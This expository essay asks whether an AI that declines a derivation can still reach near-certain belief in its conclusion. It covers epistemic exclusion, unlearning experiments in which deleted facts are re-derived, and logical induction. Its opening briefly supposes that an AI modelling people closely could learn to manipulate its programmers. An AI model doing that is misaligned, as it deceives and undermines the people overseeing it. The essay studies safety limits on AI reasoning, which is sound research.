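# Does declining a derivation prevent confident belief in its conclusion?

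## What would it mean to decline a derivation?

An epistemic exclusion is a proposed limit under which an artificial intelligence (AI) would not model some chosen part of physical or mathematical reality, or would model it only crudely, with worse predictions than it could otherwise make. *Epistemic exclusion*, a short reference entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), gives human minds as one thing people might want to exclude. An AI that models people closely could learn to manipulate its programmers. A stranger worry is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be a mind, and could suffer. Ideally, the AI would not want to model the excluded matter, so that it would keep the limit if it rewrote itself.

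The trouble is that most facts bear on many others. Yudkowsky gives two examples. The first is trying to build an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except the contents of your basement, which it neither knows nor cares about. The basement affects things outside it, such as the electricity bill, so an AI that tries to predict the rest of the world well would probably develop something that isn't technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. The second is a very good mathematician who never finds out whether 333 is prime.

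That one is small enough to work through. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself, and the ordinary way to test 333 is to hunt for a factor. Suppose the mathematician refuses to hunt. It still knows casting out nines, an old check on arithmetic in which one adds up a number's digits: the total leaves the same remainder on division by 9 as the number itself does. This works because 100 is 99 + 1 and 10 is 9 + 1, so

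333 = (3 × 99) + (3 × 9) + (3 + 3 + 3).

The number 333 equals 3 × 99 + 3 × 9 + (3 + 3 + 3). The first two terms are multiples of 9 whatever the digits are, and the remaining sum is 9. So 9 divides 333, and the mathematician has shown that 333 is not prime without searching for a divisor.

Even if the mathematician also ignored casting out nines whenever it saw 333, it could still learn the number's factors from another question. If someone asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), the product would be 333, and the question would already contain two of its factors. To stay ignorant, the mathematician would have to refuse the multiplication, and to know that it should refuse, it would first have to notice that the answer was 333.

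A derivation is an explicit chain of steps from what a reasoner already believes to a conclusion. Declining a derivation means deliberately not carrying it out despite being able to. With 333, declining one derivation left a shorter one available, and declining that one left an even shorter one.

In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build a lasting exclusion. Researchers have since worked on a related problem, unlearning, which means removing a particular fact from a trained language model. For *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yadav and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships among them and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. If a model forgets that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross but retains that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, the forgotten fact can still be deduced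 in one step. The researchers tested four unlearning methods on four models. The methods either left enough facts to deduce the target or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) also deleted supporting facts, using family ties and other relations from the Harry Potter novels. They chose the 100 target facts with the most routes leading to them, where a route is a set of other facts that together support the target. The team found 2,794 routes in a Gemma model and 3,197 in a Qwen model, or about thirty per target. With one removal method on the Gemma model, deleting the targets alone scored 0.387, where 1 would mean that no route survived. Deleting every supporting fact the team had found raised the score to 0.999, but the model then gave its old answers to only about 20% of questions on neighbouring facts, down from 93%.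 Deleting just enough supporting facts to break each discovered route scored 0.583 and kept 84% of those answers.

Unlearning removes facts, whereas a reasoner that declines a derivation keeps all its facts but doesn't combine them. If anything, declining is the harder way to stay ignorant, since all thirty routes to the conclusion remain.

### Two kinds of not knowing

Learning about the basement takes evidence, but learning about 333 takes only thought. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program one knows but whose output one has not seen. If the program's input depends on an unseen coin toss, the uncertainty is empirical, and somebody has to look at the coin to remove it. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, the uncertainty is logical, meaning that it concerns what follows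 from things one already knows, and thought alone can remove it. One can stay ignorant of a basement by keeping out of it and ignoring the clues, but staying ignorant about 333 requires the much odder step of not thinking it through.

Most practical questions involve both observation and reasoning. A high electricity bill is an observation, but concluding from it that there is a freezer downstairs takes reasoning. Whether an untried engine would run depends partly on how its materials behave, which someone must measure, and partly on what known physics implies about the design.

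*What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, a forum essay, doubts that the division between empirical and mathematical uncertainty is fundamental. It points out that nobody knows how to construct the possible world in which a coin that landed heads landed tails, so it is unfair to demand such a construction only for mathematical questions. That may well be right about possible worlds, but asking a reasoner not to look is still different in practice from asking it not to think.

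Every reasoner leaves nearly all logical implications underived. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the tree of these implications grows too large for any reasoner to hold. Declining a derivation is the special case in which the reasoner could take a step but chooses not to. Whether it declines the step or can't take it, the reasoner may still have an opinion about what the conclusion would be.

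A credence is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a reasoner gives to a statement. *Logical Uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, asks whether the googolth digit of π is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). The intuitive credence is 0.5, even though the rules of logic determine the answer. Similarly, a mathematician who refused to test 333 itself in any way could still put the chance that it is prime at about 0.2, because 67 of the whole numbers up to 333 are prime.

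Near-certainty is a credence below 1 but within a small stated margin of it, such as 0.99. The Lockean thesis is a proposal that connects such numbers to plain belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* words it, an agent should believe a proposition if and only if her degree of belief in it is above a certain threshold. "Confident belief" is belief with that threshold set at near-certainty.

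Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can lower a credence of 0.99 but can never move a credence of 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues accordingly count it as a mark of good reasoning to avoid extreme beliefs about mathematical facts without a proof. By extreme they mean 0 or 1, so a reasoner can still be nearly certain of something unproved. Anyone can claim a credence of 0.99, though, and it is worth something only if the reasoner is calibrated, meaning that its credences match how often it is right. Roughly 99 in 100 of the statements to which a calibrated reasoner gives 0.99 turn out true.

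### What a restraint could forbid, and how firmly

Saying that an AI must not know about some matter does not specify what it must not have. It might be the conclusion, which is the bare statement that P (for example, that 333 is not prime). It might be the proof, which shows why P is true. Or it might be a witness, which is an object that makes an existence claim true. "333 is not prime" is an existence claim because it means that 333 has a factor other than 1 and itself, and 9 and 37 are both witnesses to it.

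Casting out nines is a slightly misleading guide because it provides the conclusion that 333 is not prime, a proof and a factor all together, and one can have some of these without the others. Pierre de Fermat discovered in the seventeenth century that if p is an odd prime, then 2^(p − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For p = 333 the remainder is 256, so 333 is not prime. This is a complete proof, but it supplies no factor. For a number hundreds of digits long, the same calculation is still quick, while finding a factor can take vastly longer. One can also have the conclusion without a proof or a factor, by hearing it from a mathematician one trusts.

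When knowledge is dangerous, people usually fear the witness, such as a design that works or a key that fits. In *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls this a data hazard and gives as examples the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. He also lists idea hazards, where a general idea creates a risk without any detailed specification. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes merely showing that a thing is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building it. So a restraint that kept an AI from deriving the blueprint but let it reach the conclusion would remove some of the danger. How much it removed would depend on who could work out the missing details.

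Restraints also differ in strictness. The mildest rules out one route, so the mathematician may not look for factors but may add up digits. A stricter one rules out every explicit route, including digit sums, Fermat, and multiplying 3 by 111. The strictest rules out holding any credence at all, so a mathematician offered a bet on whether 333 is prime could give no odds, not even the 0.2 that comes from counting primes. Yudkowsky's full exclusion looks like this strictest kind, since the AI is not to model the matter at all. His looser version, in which the AI may use a deliberately restricted model, would allow something like the 0.2 but nothing sharper.

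Two of these cases are easy. Refusing a single derivation clearly does not prevent confident belief in its conclusion, as the digits of 333 show. Refusing to hold any credence prevents it by definition, though it is unclear whether a capable reasoner could be built that way. The hard case is a reasoner that refuses every explicit derivation of an answer but still has opinions about it.

### The argument against relying on restraint

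There is a short argument that such a refusal achieves little. It has four premises:

1. A capable reasoner holds credences on statements that it has not derived.
2. Some of these credences reach near-certainty.
3. Declining a derivation stops only the derivation.
4. The danger comes with the confident belief.

Therefore restraint on explicit inference is a weak safeguard.

The argument is incomplete. Its second premise is about *some* credences, and the conclusion follows only if these include credences about the matters someone wants to exclude. A reasoner that declines to compute a far-off digit of π, and has no quick way to guess it, is left with a credence of about 0.1 that the digit is a 7, so declining does prevent confident belief in that case. Declining is a strong safeguard if dangerous questions resemble distant digits, but hardly a safeguard if they resemble the question about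 333, which has several short routes to the answer.

The first premise sounds like common sense, since mathematicians often have views about unproved conjectures, but standard probability theory does not allow for it. The theory assumes logical omniscience, the idealisation that a reasoner believes every consequence of its beliefs, and such a reasoner would have no uncertainty about mathematics. The first question is therefore whether a reasoner can *rationally* assign probabilities to statements it has not proved.

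How high those probabilities can go is partly a theoretical question and partly a question about mathematical practice. The theoretical part is how logical induction (a method for setting credences on unproved statements) becomes nearly certain of a statement before it is proved, and what happens to it when someone withholds the forbidden theorem from the proofs that the reasoner sees. The practical part is how sure anyone can be of a mathematical statement without a proof.

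The word "only" is the weak point in the third premise. The decision to decline might itself reveal what the derivation would have shown. Or people and AI models might often reach an answer before they work it out, in which case declining would come too late. Either possibility would make declining less effective than the premise implies.

The fourth premise depends on the difference between a conclusion, such as that a design exists, and a witness, which is the design itself. If being sure that a design exists does not give a reasoner the design, then near-certainty may be fairly harmless in the cases that frighten people most. A restraint on inference could then protect something even if it failed to prevent belief. Yudkowsky allowed that an exclusion might only need to be good enough for its practical purpose, which leaves open what such a restraint can protect if it does not keep the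 reasoner ignorant.

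## Can a reasoner rationally hold probabilities on statements it has not proved?

A credence of about 0.1 that some far-off digit of π is a 7 seems sensible, though standard probability theory forbids it. It is also odd because, as Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the digits of π are not random, and when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that they are evenly spread.

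Probability theory's assumption of logical omniscience comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. For example, a card can't be a heart without being red, so "red" must be at least as probable as "heart". Garrabrant and colleagues apply the rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it holds wherever 1 + 1 = 2 holds, because both are truths of mathematics, and in that sense 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. Everyone gives 1 + 1 = 2 a credence of 1, so everyone must give the claim about the digit a credence of 1 too. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applies to its denial, and the claim gets 0. The argument works for any theorem, however long its proof.

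The philosophy paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) describes someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory of personal probability, she must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The example came from the statistician Leonard Savage, who wanted to extend the theory to account for the cost of thinking. He left the problem largely unsolved. Several others have tried to solve it, and they differ in how much doubt they allow someone who hasn't drawn an inference.

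### How much doubt the repairs allow

The statistician I. J. Good saw the difficulty in 1950 and proposed relaxing the demand for consistency when the reasoner has limited powers. In 1977 he called a credence that changes through thought alone a "dynamic probability". In chess, for example, everything relevant is on the board, yet a player's probability that a move wins goes up and down as she calculates. On this approach she may keep her old credence until she has done the calculation, and then she has to revise it.

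Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), examines a scheme much like Good's and finds that it gives almost no guidance on how to revise probabilities after a logical discovery. Suppose a scientist assigns a probability of 0.4 to a theory, and 0.3 to the theory and a certain observation both being true. She then discovers that the theory implies the observation, so the two probabilities must be equal. She could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or move both to 0.6. The scheme permits all of these, so her discovery could count against the theory, leave its probability unchanged, or count for it.

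Hacking's own repair makes a person's obligations depend on what she has worked out. Roughly, a situation counts as possible for her until something she has observed or reasoned through rules it out. The mathematician from the previous section knows P, that the digits of 333 add up to 9. She also knows that P implies Q, that 333 is not prime. But she has never used these two facts to infer Q. For her, then, it is still possible that P is true, that P implies Q, and that Q is false. That combination is actually impossible, but she hasn't noticed this, so she may give Q a credence below 1.

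Hacking's rule determines which situations are open but lets her weight them as she likes, so it doesn't fix her probability for Q. Counting the primes up to 333 suggests about 0.8, but the rule also allows 0.1 or 0.999. She may therefore doubt Q or be nearly certain of it, and her failure to combine P with "P implies Q" gives her no reason to favor either.

A reasoner who has not derived a statement must get its probability from something else, often how frequently similar statements are true. For a large number N that nobody has tested, Yuan suggests a probability of about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N that it is prime. For a number near 10^100, this is about 1 in 230. Someone who refuses to test such a number in any way can therefore be about 99.6% sure that it is not prime, provided she has no reason to think that whoever chose it was looking for a prime. The same method gives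 a probability of 0.1 that a digit of π she has not computed has a particular value. She has declined the derivation in both cases, and her confidence differs because the background frequencies differ.

Garber is stricter than Hacking. He treats "A implies B" as a separate statement with its own credence and ignores its internal structure. He adds one condition, that the probability that A, "A implies B" and B are all true must equal the probability that the first two are both true. A reasoner may doubt whether A implies B, but can't accept both A and the implication while doubting B. This rules out Hacking's case, because if the mathematician is certain of P and certain that P implies Q, she must be certain of Q, whether or not she has gone through the step.

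The condition also sets a minimum credence for a conclusion when she is less than certain of its premises. If she gives 0.99 to A and 0.99 to "A implies B", the chance that at least one of them is false is at most 0.02. Both are then true with probability at least 0.98, so she must give B at least 0.98. Declining to derive B in this single step therefore hardly protects her from believing it. Over longer chains the errors can add up. If she gives 0.99 to the starting point and to each of ten successive implications, the minimum credence in the conclusion falls to 0.89, and with a hundred implications it falls to zero. If she has no firm opinion about whether the implications hold, the minimum is low even for a short chain.

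Garber proved that his condition leaves room for doubt by constructing credences that satisfy it and give nearly every implication a value strictly between 0 and 1. He was interested in how scientists use old evidence. For example, Einstein's theory of gravity gained support from the discovery that it accounted for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for over half a century. In one of Garber's numerical examples, a scientist is certain of the evidence and gives the theory a probability of 0.4. She raises this to 0.75 when she learns that the theory implies the evidence, but would stay at 0.4 if she declined to find out.

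Garber makes this possible by giving up on a single language that could express all of science. The reasoner works instead with a short list of statements relevant to the problem. She must still recognise simple truths of logic built from those statements, such as "A or not A". The logician Haim Gaifman made a related proposal in 2004, in which a reasoner needs to be consistent only within a limited set of sentences. If the proof of a theorem uses sentences outside that set, she may doubt the theorem.

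### Whether the doubt is excusable

All these repairs assume that doubting a theorem can be rational, which some philosophers deny. The usual argument is about betting. A mathematician who gives 0.8 to "333 is not prime" thinks $80 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if 333 isn't prime, so she would sell one for $85. Because 333 is not prime, the ticket is certain to pay out and she will lose $15. Credences that commit a person to a sure loss are supposed to be irrational, and any credence below 1 in a theorem commits her to one.

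Declan Smithies is among those who accept the conclusion. In his view, ideal rationality requires omniscience about logic, though not about empirical facts, and limited creatures fall short of the ideal. Declining a derivation would then, if anything, make a person's position worse, since she has a doubt she ought not to have and choosing not to look does not excuse it.

Garber thinks this treats logic and observation too differently. He says that not knowing the least prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. The betting argument isn't decisive either. The seller of the ticket loses in every *logically* possible situation, but she can't tell that from what she knows, and people don't usually call a bet irrational just because it was going to lose.

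The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed Hacking's idea along these lines and extended it to learning. On his account, thinking works much as observing does, by ruling out situations that a person had considered possible. When the mathematician puts P and "P implies Q" together, she rules out the situations in which Q is false, and her credence in Q goes to 1. One worry is that this account seems to leave no grounds for criticizing someone who never thinks anything through. Pettigrew answers with Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information. If getting information uses no resources, a person can't expect to do worse by getting it before she decides. If it does use resources, she should get it when the expected improvement in her decision is worth more than those resources.

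Suppose the mathematician will win $100 for saying correctly whether 333 is prime. Without checking, she would say it isn't and expect $80. By checking, she can be sure of the $100, so the check is worth up to $20 to her. If the effort of checking matters less to her than $20, declining to check is a mistake, but her credence of 0.8 was still reasonable given what she had worked out. The theorem implies that a being that could reason instantly and without effort should do all the reasoning there is, which is Pettigrew's explanation of why omniscience looks like an ideal.

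This seems the better view of deliberate restraint, because it separates whether someone should have done the reasoning from what she should believe if she hasn't, which Smithies's standard conflates. It also shows that a restraint would be harder to keep when more depends on the answer, since the reasoner would gain more by breaking it. But the dispute matters less to near-certainty. Smithies's standard makes a credence of 0.99 in a theorem too low, while Hacking's allows it, but neither gives a reasoner any ground for keeping its credence down because it has declined the proof.

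### Certainty from examples alone

One proposal would go much further and take a reasoner all the way to certainty without a proof. In 1964 Gaifman introduced a condition on statements of the form "every x has F". *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, describes it as tying the probability of such a statement to the limit of the probabilities of finite conjunctions. In symbols,

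P(every x has F) = limit, as n grows, of P(0 has F, and 1 has F, ..., and n has F).

One demand on learning is that a reasoner's credence in a general statement should approach 1 as the reasoner sees more and more instances and never an exception. Anyone who could meet this demand could decline every proof of a true generalisation and still become almost certain of it by checking cases.

No computable method can meet Gaifman's demand without a serious flaw elsewhere. Garrabrant and colleagues report a 2013 proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computer program can produce credences that settle down to values satisfying Gaifman's demand, non-dogmatism and a weak form of coherence all at once. Non-dogmatism is the rule, discussed earlier, against settling on 0 or 1 without a proof or disproof.

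A sentence about the credence assigned to it shows why. If a program prints a credence for every statement each day, we can define G as the sentence "for every positive whole number m, there is a day after day m on which the program's credence in G is below 1/m". Kurt Gödel found a technique for expressing sentences like this in arithmetic.

Suppose G is false. Then for some m, the credence in G is at least 1/m on every day after day m. Anyone can check each instance of this generalisation by running the program, so by Gaifman's demand the credence in it must go to 1. The generalisation contradicts G, so by coherence the credence in G must go to 0, which is impossible if it stays at or above 1/m. So G must be true. The credence in G therefore keeps dropping below smaller and smaller fractions, and if it settles anywhere, it settles at 0. The program would then completely reject a true statement,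 which non-dogmatism rules out.

The result concerns a method that has to succeed with *every* true generalisation. It doesn't stop a reasoner from reaching 0.99 on a particular one that it has never proved. But it does mean that examples alone can't replace proof in every case, at least for a reasoner that stays open-minded. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues devised, drops Gaifman's condition and keeps the others.

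Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, combine Gaifman's condition with the ordinary rules of probability and a credence of 1 in whatever follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic. They show that these requirements together force a credence of 1 in every truth of arithmetic and 0 in every falsehood. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, a finite calculation proves each instance, so each instance gets 1, and so does every finite conjunction of instances. Gaifman's condition then gives 1 to the conjecture itself. Repeating the argument for more complicated statements extends the result to all of arithmetic. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no program can compute these credences.

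The three then drop Gaifman's condition and require only that credences respect provability, which means that every theorem gets probability 1 and that the probabilities of provably incompatible statements add up. Such credences exist. One can construct them by going through all sentences in order, accepting each unless those already accepted refute it, and then taking a weighted average of several lists made this way. A computer can approach the resulting numbers but can't calculate them, and there is no way to tell at any stage how close it has come or whether its current figure is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues also prove that no credences of this kind can be approached steadily from below or from above, so no other construction would do better.

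A person who misses a theorem might be blamed for not thinking long enough, but no machine, however fast, can have credences that are omniscient about arithmetic. Smithies could reply that omniscience can be an ideal without being attainable. Even so, it would be strange to judge an AI that declines a derivation by a standard that no AI could meet even if it declined nothing. Mercier and colleagues suggest seeking a middle ground, in which a reasoner need not know every theorem but must be able to conclude B once it has learned A and learned that A implies B. That is close to Garber's condition, and it does not apply to a reasoner that has declined to find out whether A implies B.

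## How does logical induction become nearly certain before a proof, and when does it stay unsure?

Someone who has declined to find out whether A implies B may still suspect that it does. Logical induction is an attempt to cover that case.

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the betting test from the previous section but made it easier to pass. Under the old test, the mathematician was irrational because she took one sure loss by selling her ticket on 333 too cheaply. A reasoner fails the new test only if some bettor with limited computing time can win money from it without limit while risking no more than a fixed sum.

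### Credences as prices

In logical induction, a reasoner's credence in a mathematical statement is the price at which it must buy or sell a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets new prices every day, and Garrabrant and colleagues picture the result as a spreadsheet with a row for each statement and a column for each day. Recording the prices separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people already know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count a long row of ones to find out whether its sum is even.

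The deductive process is a growing list of proved sentences that the reasoner sees day by day. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every sentence with a proof of at most n characters from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Every theorem that follows from these axioms eventually appears on the list, though possibly very late.

Traders bet on statements that may stay open for a long time, so Garrabrant and colleagues use "worlds" to value unsettled bets. A world labels every sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day n if it labels everything on that day's list true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can still contain a mathematical impossibility that nobody has exposed yet, much like the situations Hacking's reasoner has not ruled out.

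Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, spending $5. Then "A or B" appears on the list. At least one of the two is now true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10. The trader has made at least $5 without knowing which statement is true, and would have done so even if the theory could prove neither A nor B. So a trader can profit from inconsistent prices without knowing anything about the subject.

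A trader is a program that produces a trading rule each day. The rule takes the prices so far, including that day's, and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The trader must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to produce its rule for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A trader whose time grew like 2ⁿ would be too slow. The rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices makes only a tiny change in the trade.

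A trader *exploits* the prices if the value of its holdings, measured in each day's plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence reaches the list on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. By day 300 it has spent $150 on shares worth $300, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that.

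The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the prices. A reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

### Prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues described a computer program and proved that it meets the criterion. It isn't obvious that this is possible, since the traders see the day's prices before they trade.

The program starts with the easy case of setting a price against one trader whose rule is known. Say the rule is to buy 0.7 − p shares of a sentence when its price is p, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.5 the trader buys 0.2 shares, and at 0.8 it sells 0.1. At 0.7 it doesn't trade, so it can't make money. The general method is to raise a price when the trader would buy and lower it when the trader would sell. With many sentences, changing one price can alter the trader's demand for the others, but Brouwer's fixed-point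 theorem, a result about continuous functions, guarantees that some set of prices needs no further adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it can't profit.

The trading rules have to be continuous because otherwise a trader could have a rule that makes it trade at every price. For example, if a sentence states that its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader could buy it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so no price would stop the trading.

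The exact balancing prices may not be fractions that a computer can write down, so the program searches for fractions close enough to them that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The gains over all days add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is $1.

To deal with all efficient traders at once, the program merges them into one. It can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cutting off any program that overruns. It gives each trader a series of budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales the trades down so that no budget can be overspent in a plausible world. The kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b) in the merged trader, and only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the calculation finite. If any trader could win without limit, the merged trader would too, because it would receive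 a fixed fraction of those winnings while all the others together could lose at most $2. But the program sets its prices so that the merged trader gains less than $1, which means no trader on the list can win without limit.

A simplified case with two traders shows where the credences come from. One buys 0.9 − p shares and has a weight of 1/2, and the other buys 0.3 − p shares and has a weight of 1/4. Their combined demand is zero at a price of 0.7, which is the weighted average of their two opinions. If the second trader then makes bad bets until it is $3 down in some plausible world, it uses up its budgets of $1, $2 and $3 and keeps only an eighth of its original weight. The price then rises to about 0.86. In this way, traders that fail to spot real patterns gradually lose influence to those that do.

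### Near-certainty ahead of proof

Provability induction is the theorem that matters most for declined derivations. It applies to any endless sequence of theorems S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on if an efficient program can write down the nth one. The program doesn't have to prove them. A logical inductor's credence in Sₙ on day n then approaches 1 as n grows. If the sequence instead consists of statements that the theory can refute, the credence approaches 0.

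Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a slow computer program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the theory can't prove this for all inputs at once. Let Sₙ be the statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Running the program on n proves Sₙ, so each Sₙ is a theorem, but the run may take far longer than writing the statement. Say the program needs 1 day for the first input and ten times as long for each one after that. The twentieth run would last 10¹⁹ days, about two million times the age of the universe. Once a logical inductor has learned the pattern, it is nearly certain of each Sₙ by day n, without waiting for the run to finish.

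Suppose the price of Sₙ on day n fell to 0.90 or below infinitely many times. A trader could buy one share on such a day for at most 90 cents, then wait for the deductive process to settle that statement. Since Sₙ is a theorem, this eventually happens, and the share is then worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader has gained at least 10 cents and can look for the next low price. It never risks more than 90 cents, but it earns at least $1 after ten rounds, at least $100 after a thousand, and so on without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the price of Sₙ on day n can be 0.90 or less only finitely many times.

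The same argument works at 0.99, where the trader gains a cent a round, and at any other price below 1. So for any margin, there is a day after which the credence in each new Sₙ is within that margin of certainty.

The actual proof adjusts this trader in two ways to make it legal. To keep its rule continuous, the trader buys a small fraction of a share when the price is just below 0.95 and increases this to a whole share at 0.90, still gaining at least 5 cents per share. Checking whether the list of proofs has settled a statement may take a long time, so the trader spends a limited number of steps on checking each day and treats the statement as open until a check succeeds. This slows the trader down, but its winnings still grow without limit.

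The trader never runs the slow program and has no explanation for why the outputs are always 0, 1 or 2. It profits because statements of a certain form keep turning out true when the price is too low. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan produced striking formulas, often without rigorous proofs, and Hardy set about verifying them. In the analogy, a long record of proofs of earlier claims leads Hardy to trust later ones he hasn't proved, even those whose proofs are far beyond him.

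The pairing of the nth statement with day n is arbitrary. The statements S₁, S₄, S₉, S₁₆ and so on are also an efficient sequence of theorems, so for large enough n, the inductor is nearly certain of statement number n² by day n. A further theorem guarantees that, after a certain point, the credence in each new Sₙ is close to 1 on day n and remains so on every later day.

The inductor also learns how statements are related. It may be hard to judge whether the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, but the inductor's credences in these three possibilities come to add up to about 1. Suppose also that the slow program provably outputs 0 on every input for which a second program reports an error. The inductor's credence that the slow program outputs 0 will then eventually be at least as high as its credence that the second program reports an error on the same input, to within a shrinking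 margin.

This goes beyond Garber's condition, which applies only to the extent that a reasoner believes the implication. A logical inductor has to respect an implication it has never seen proved, if the implication belongs to an efficiently written sequence of provable ones. So if A and B fit a pattern that has held many times before, declining to check whether A implies B doesn't free the reasoner to doubt B.

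### Where credence stays at the frequency

If one in fifty of Ramanujan's claims had been false, and nothing had distinguished the false ones, Hardy should have settled on a probability of 0.98 for each new claim rather than becoming nearly certain of it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors do the same in such cases.

The theorem is about pseudorandom sequences of statements. Each statement is provable or refutable, but the reasoner has no efficient way to tell which are true. More exactly, a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if a proportion p of its statements are true in the long run, and the same holds for every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule could select, even a rule that uses the inductor's own prices. For any such sequence, the inductor's credence in the nth statement on day n approaches p as n grows.

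"Logical Induction" gives an example using digits of π at positions set by the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The nth statement is that the digit at the nth position is a 7. Nobody has proved that this sequence is pseudorandom, but if it is pseudorandom with frequency 0.1, a logical inductor's credence in the statements settles at 0.1.

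If the price kept falling to 5 cents, a trader could again make money by buying a share each time. A thousand shares would cost at most $50, and about a hundred of them would pay $1 each. If the price kept rising to 15 cents, the trader could sell instead, taking in at least $150 for a thousand shares and paying out about $100. In both cases the trader limits its risk by having at most one unsettled share at a time. Only a price near 10 cents leaves it with nothing to gain. The credence in any one of these claims should then stay near 10% until someone finds a better way of guessing the digit or computes it, which moves the credence to 0 or 1.

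These digits are unpredictable only to a reasoner with limited resources. If the nth statement were about the nth digit of π, a trader could compute the digit, because the time this takes grows only polynomially with n. The trader could then pick the true statement from "the nth digit is a 7" and "the nth digit is not a 7" for each n, and these true statements would form an efficient sequence of theorems. By provability induction, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain of them. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method doesn't depend on polynomial time. If traders have less time, such as n² steps, the method gives a weaker reasoner to which more things look random.

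Someone who wants to keep an AI ignorant can't tell from a question alone whether its answer is safely unpredictable. That also depends on how much computing the AI can do and which shortcuts it has found. Secret keys are the clearest case in which people deliberately try to make guessing hard for everyone, but nobody has made that effort for most other questions.

A reasoner can be nearly certain of some claims about even a fully pseudorandom sequence. If it considers all 100 possible pairs of digits equally likely at two adjacent remote positions, its credence that the digits are not both 7 is 0.99. The reasoner still doesn't know either digit, so this near-certainty is of little use.

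Partial patterns fall between the full pattern and pure chance. Suppose the slow program outputs 2 on 60% of the inputs for which a second, quicker program outputs 17, and on 20% of the rest, and nothing else helps predict its output. The credence in "outputs 2" will then be about 0.6 when the quicker program outputs 17 and about 0.2 when it doesn't.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of calibration. If a logical inductor gives about 0.99 to infinitely many statements in an efficient sequence, and the proportion of those that are true converges, it converges to about 0.99. The proportion might not converge if, for example, the statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each group is all true if its own remote digit of π is even and all false otherwise. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give each statement 0.5, but a group of a billion statements will be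 all true or all false, so the reasoner's record will look terrible for a long time even though it has done nothing wrong. A run of successes in closely related statements can therefore make a reasoner look much better calibrated, or much worse, than it is.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these theorems are about long sequences and imply nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if one takes a logical inductor and sets all its prices to 0 on day 23, the result is still a logical inductor. A trader can make money on that day, but only a finite amount, and the criterion rules out only unlimited winnings. The same would hold if one set all the prices to 0 for the first million days.

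So the criterion allows any credence in "333 is not prime" on day 23. It also allows any credence in a one-off claim, such as the claim that a certain untried design would work. Any single claim belongs to many sequences, but the guarantee for each sequence begins only after some unknown number of terms, and the claim might come before that point in all of them.

The survey *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes programs that can read each other's code before they decide whether to cooperate. One design cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. A program that meets an unfamiliar opponent may need some degree of confidence before it has a proof, and Levine presents logical induction as one way to supply it. This makes sense for a program that meets a long series of opponents and later sees proofs of what they did. In a single meeting, though,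 a program could have any credence and still satisfy the logical induction criterion.

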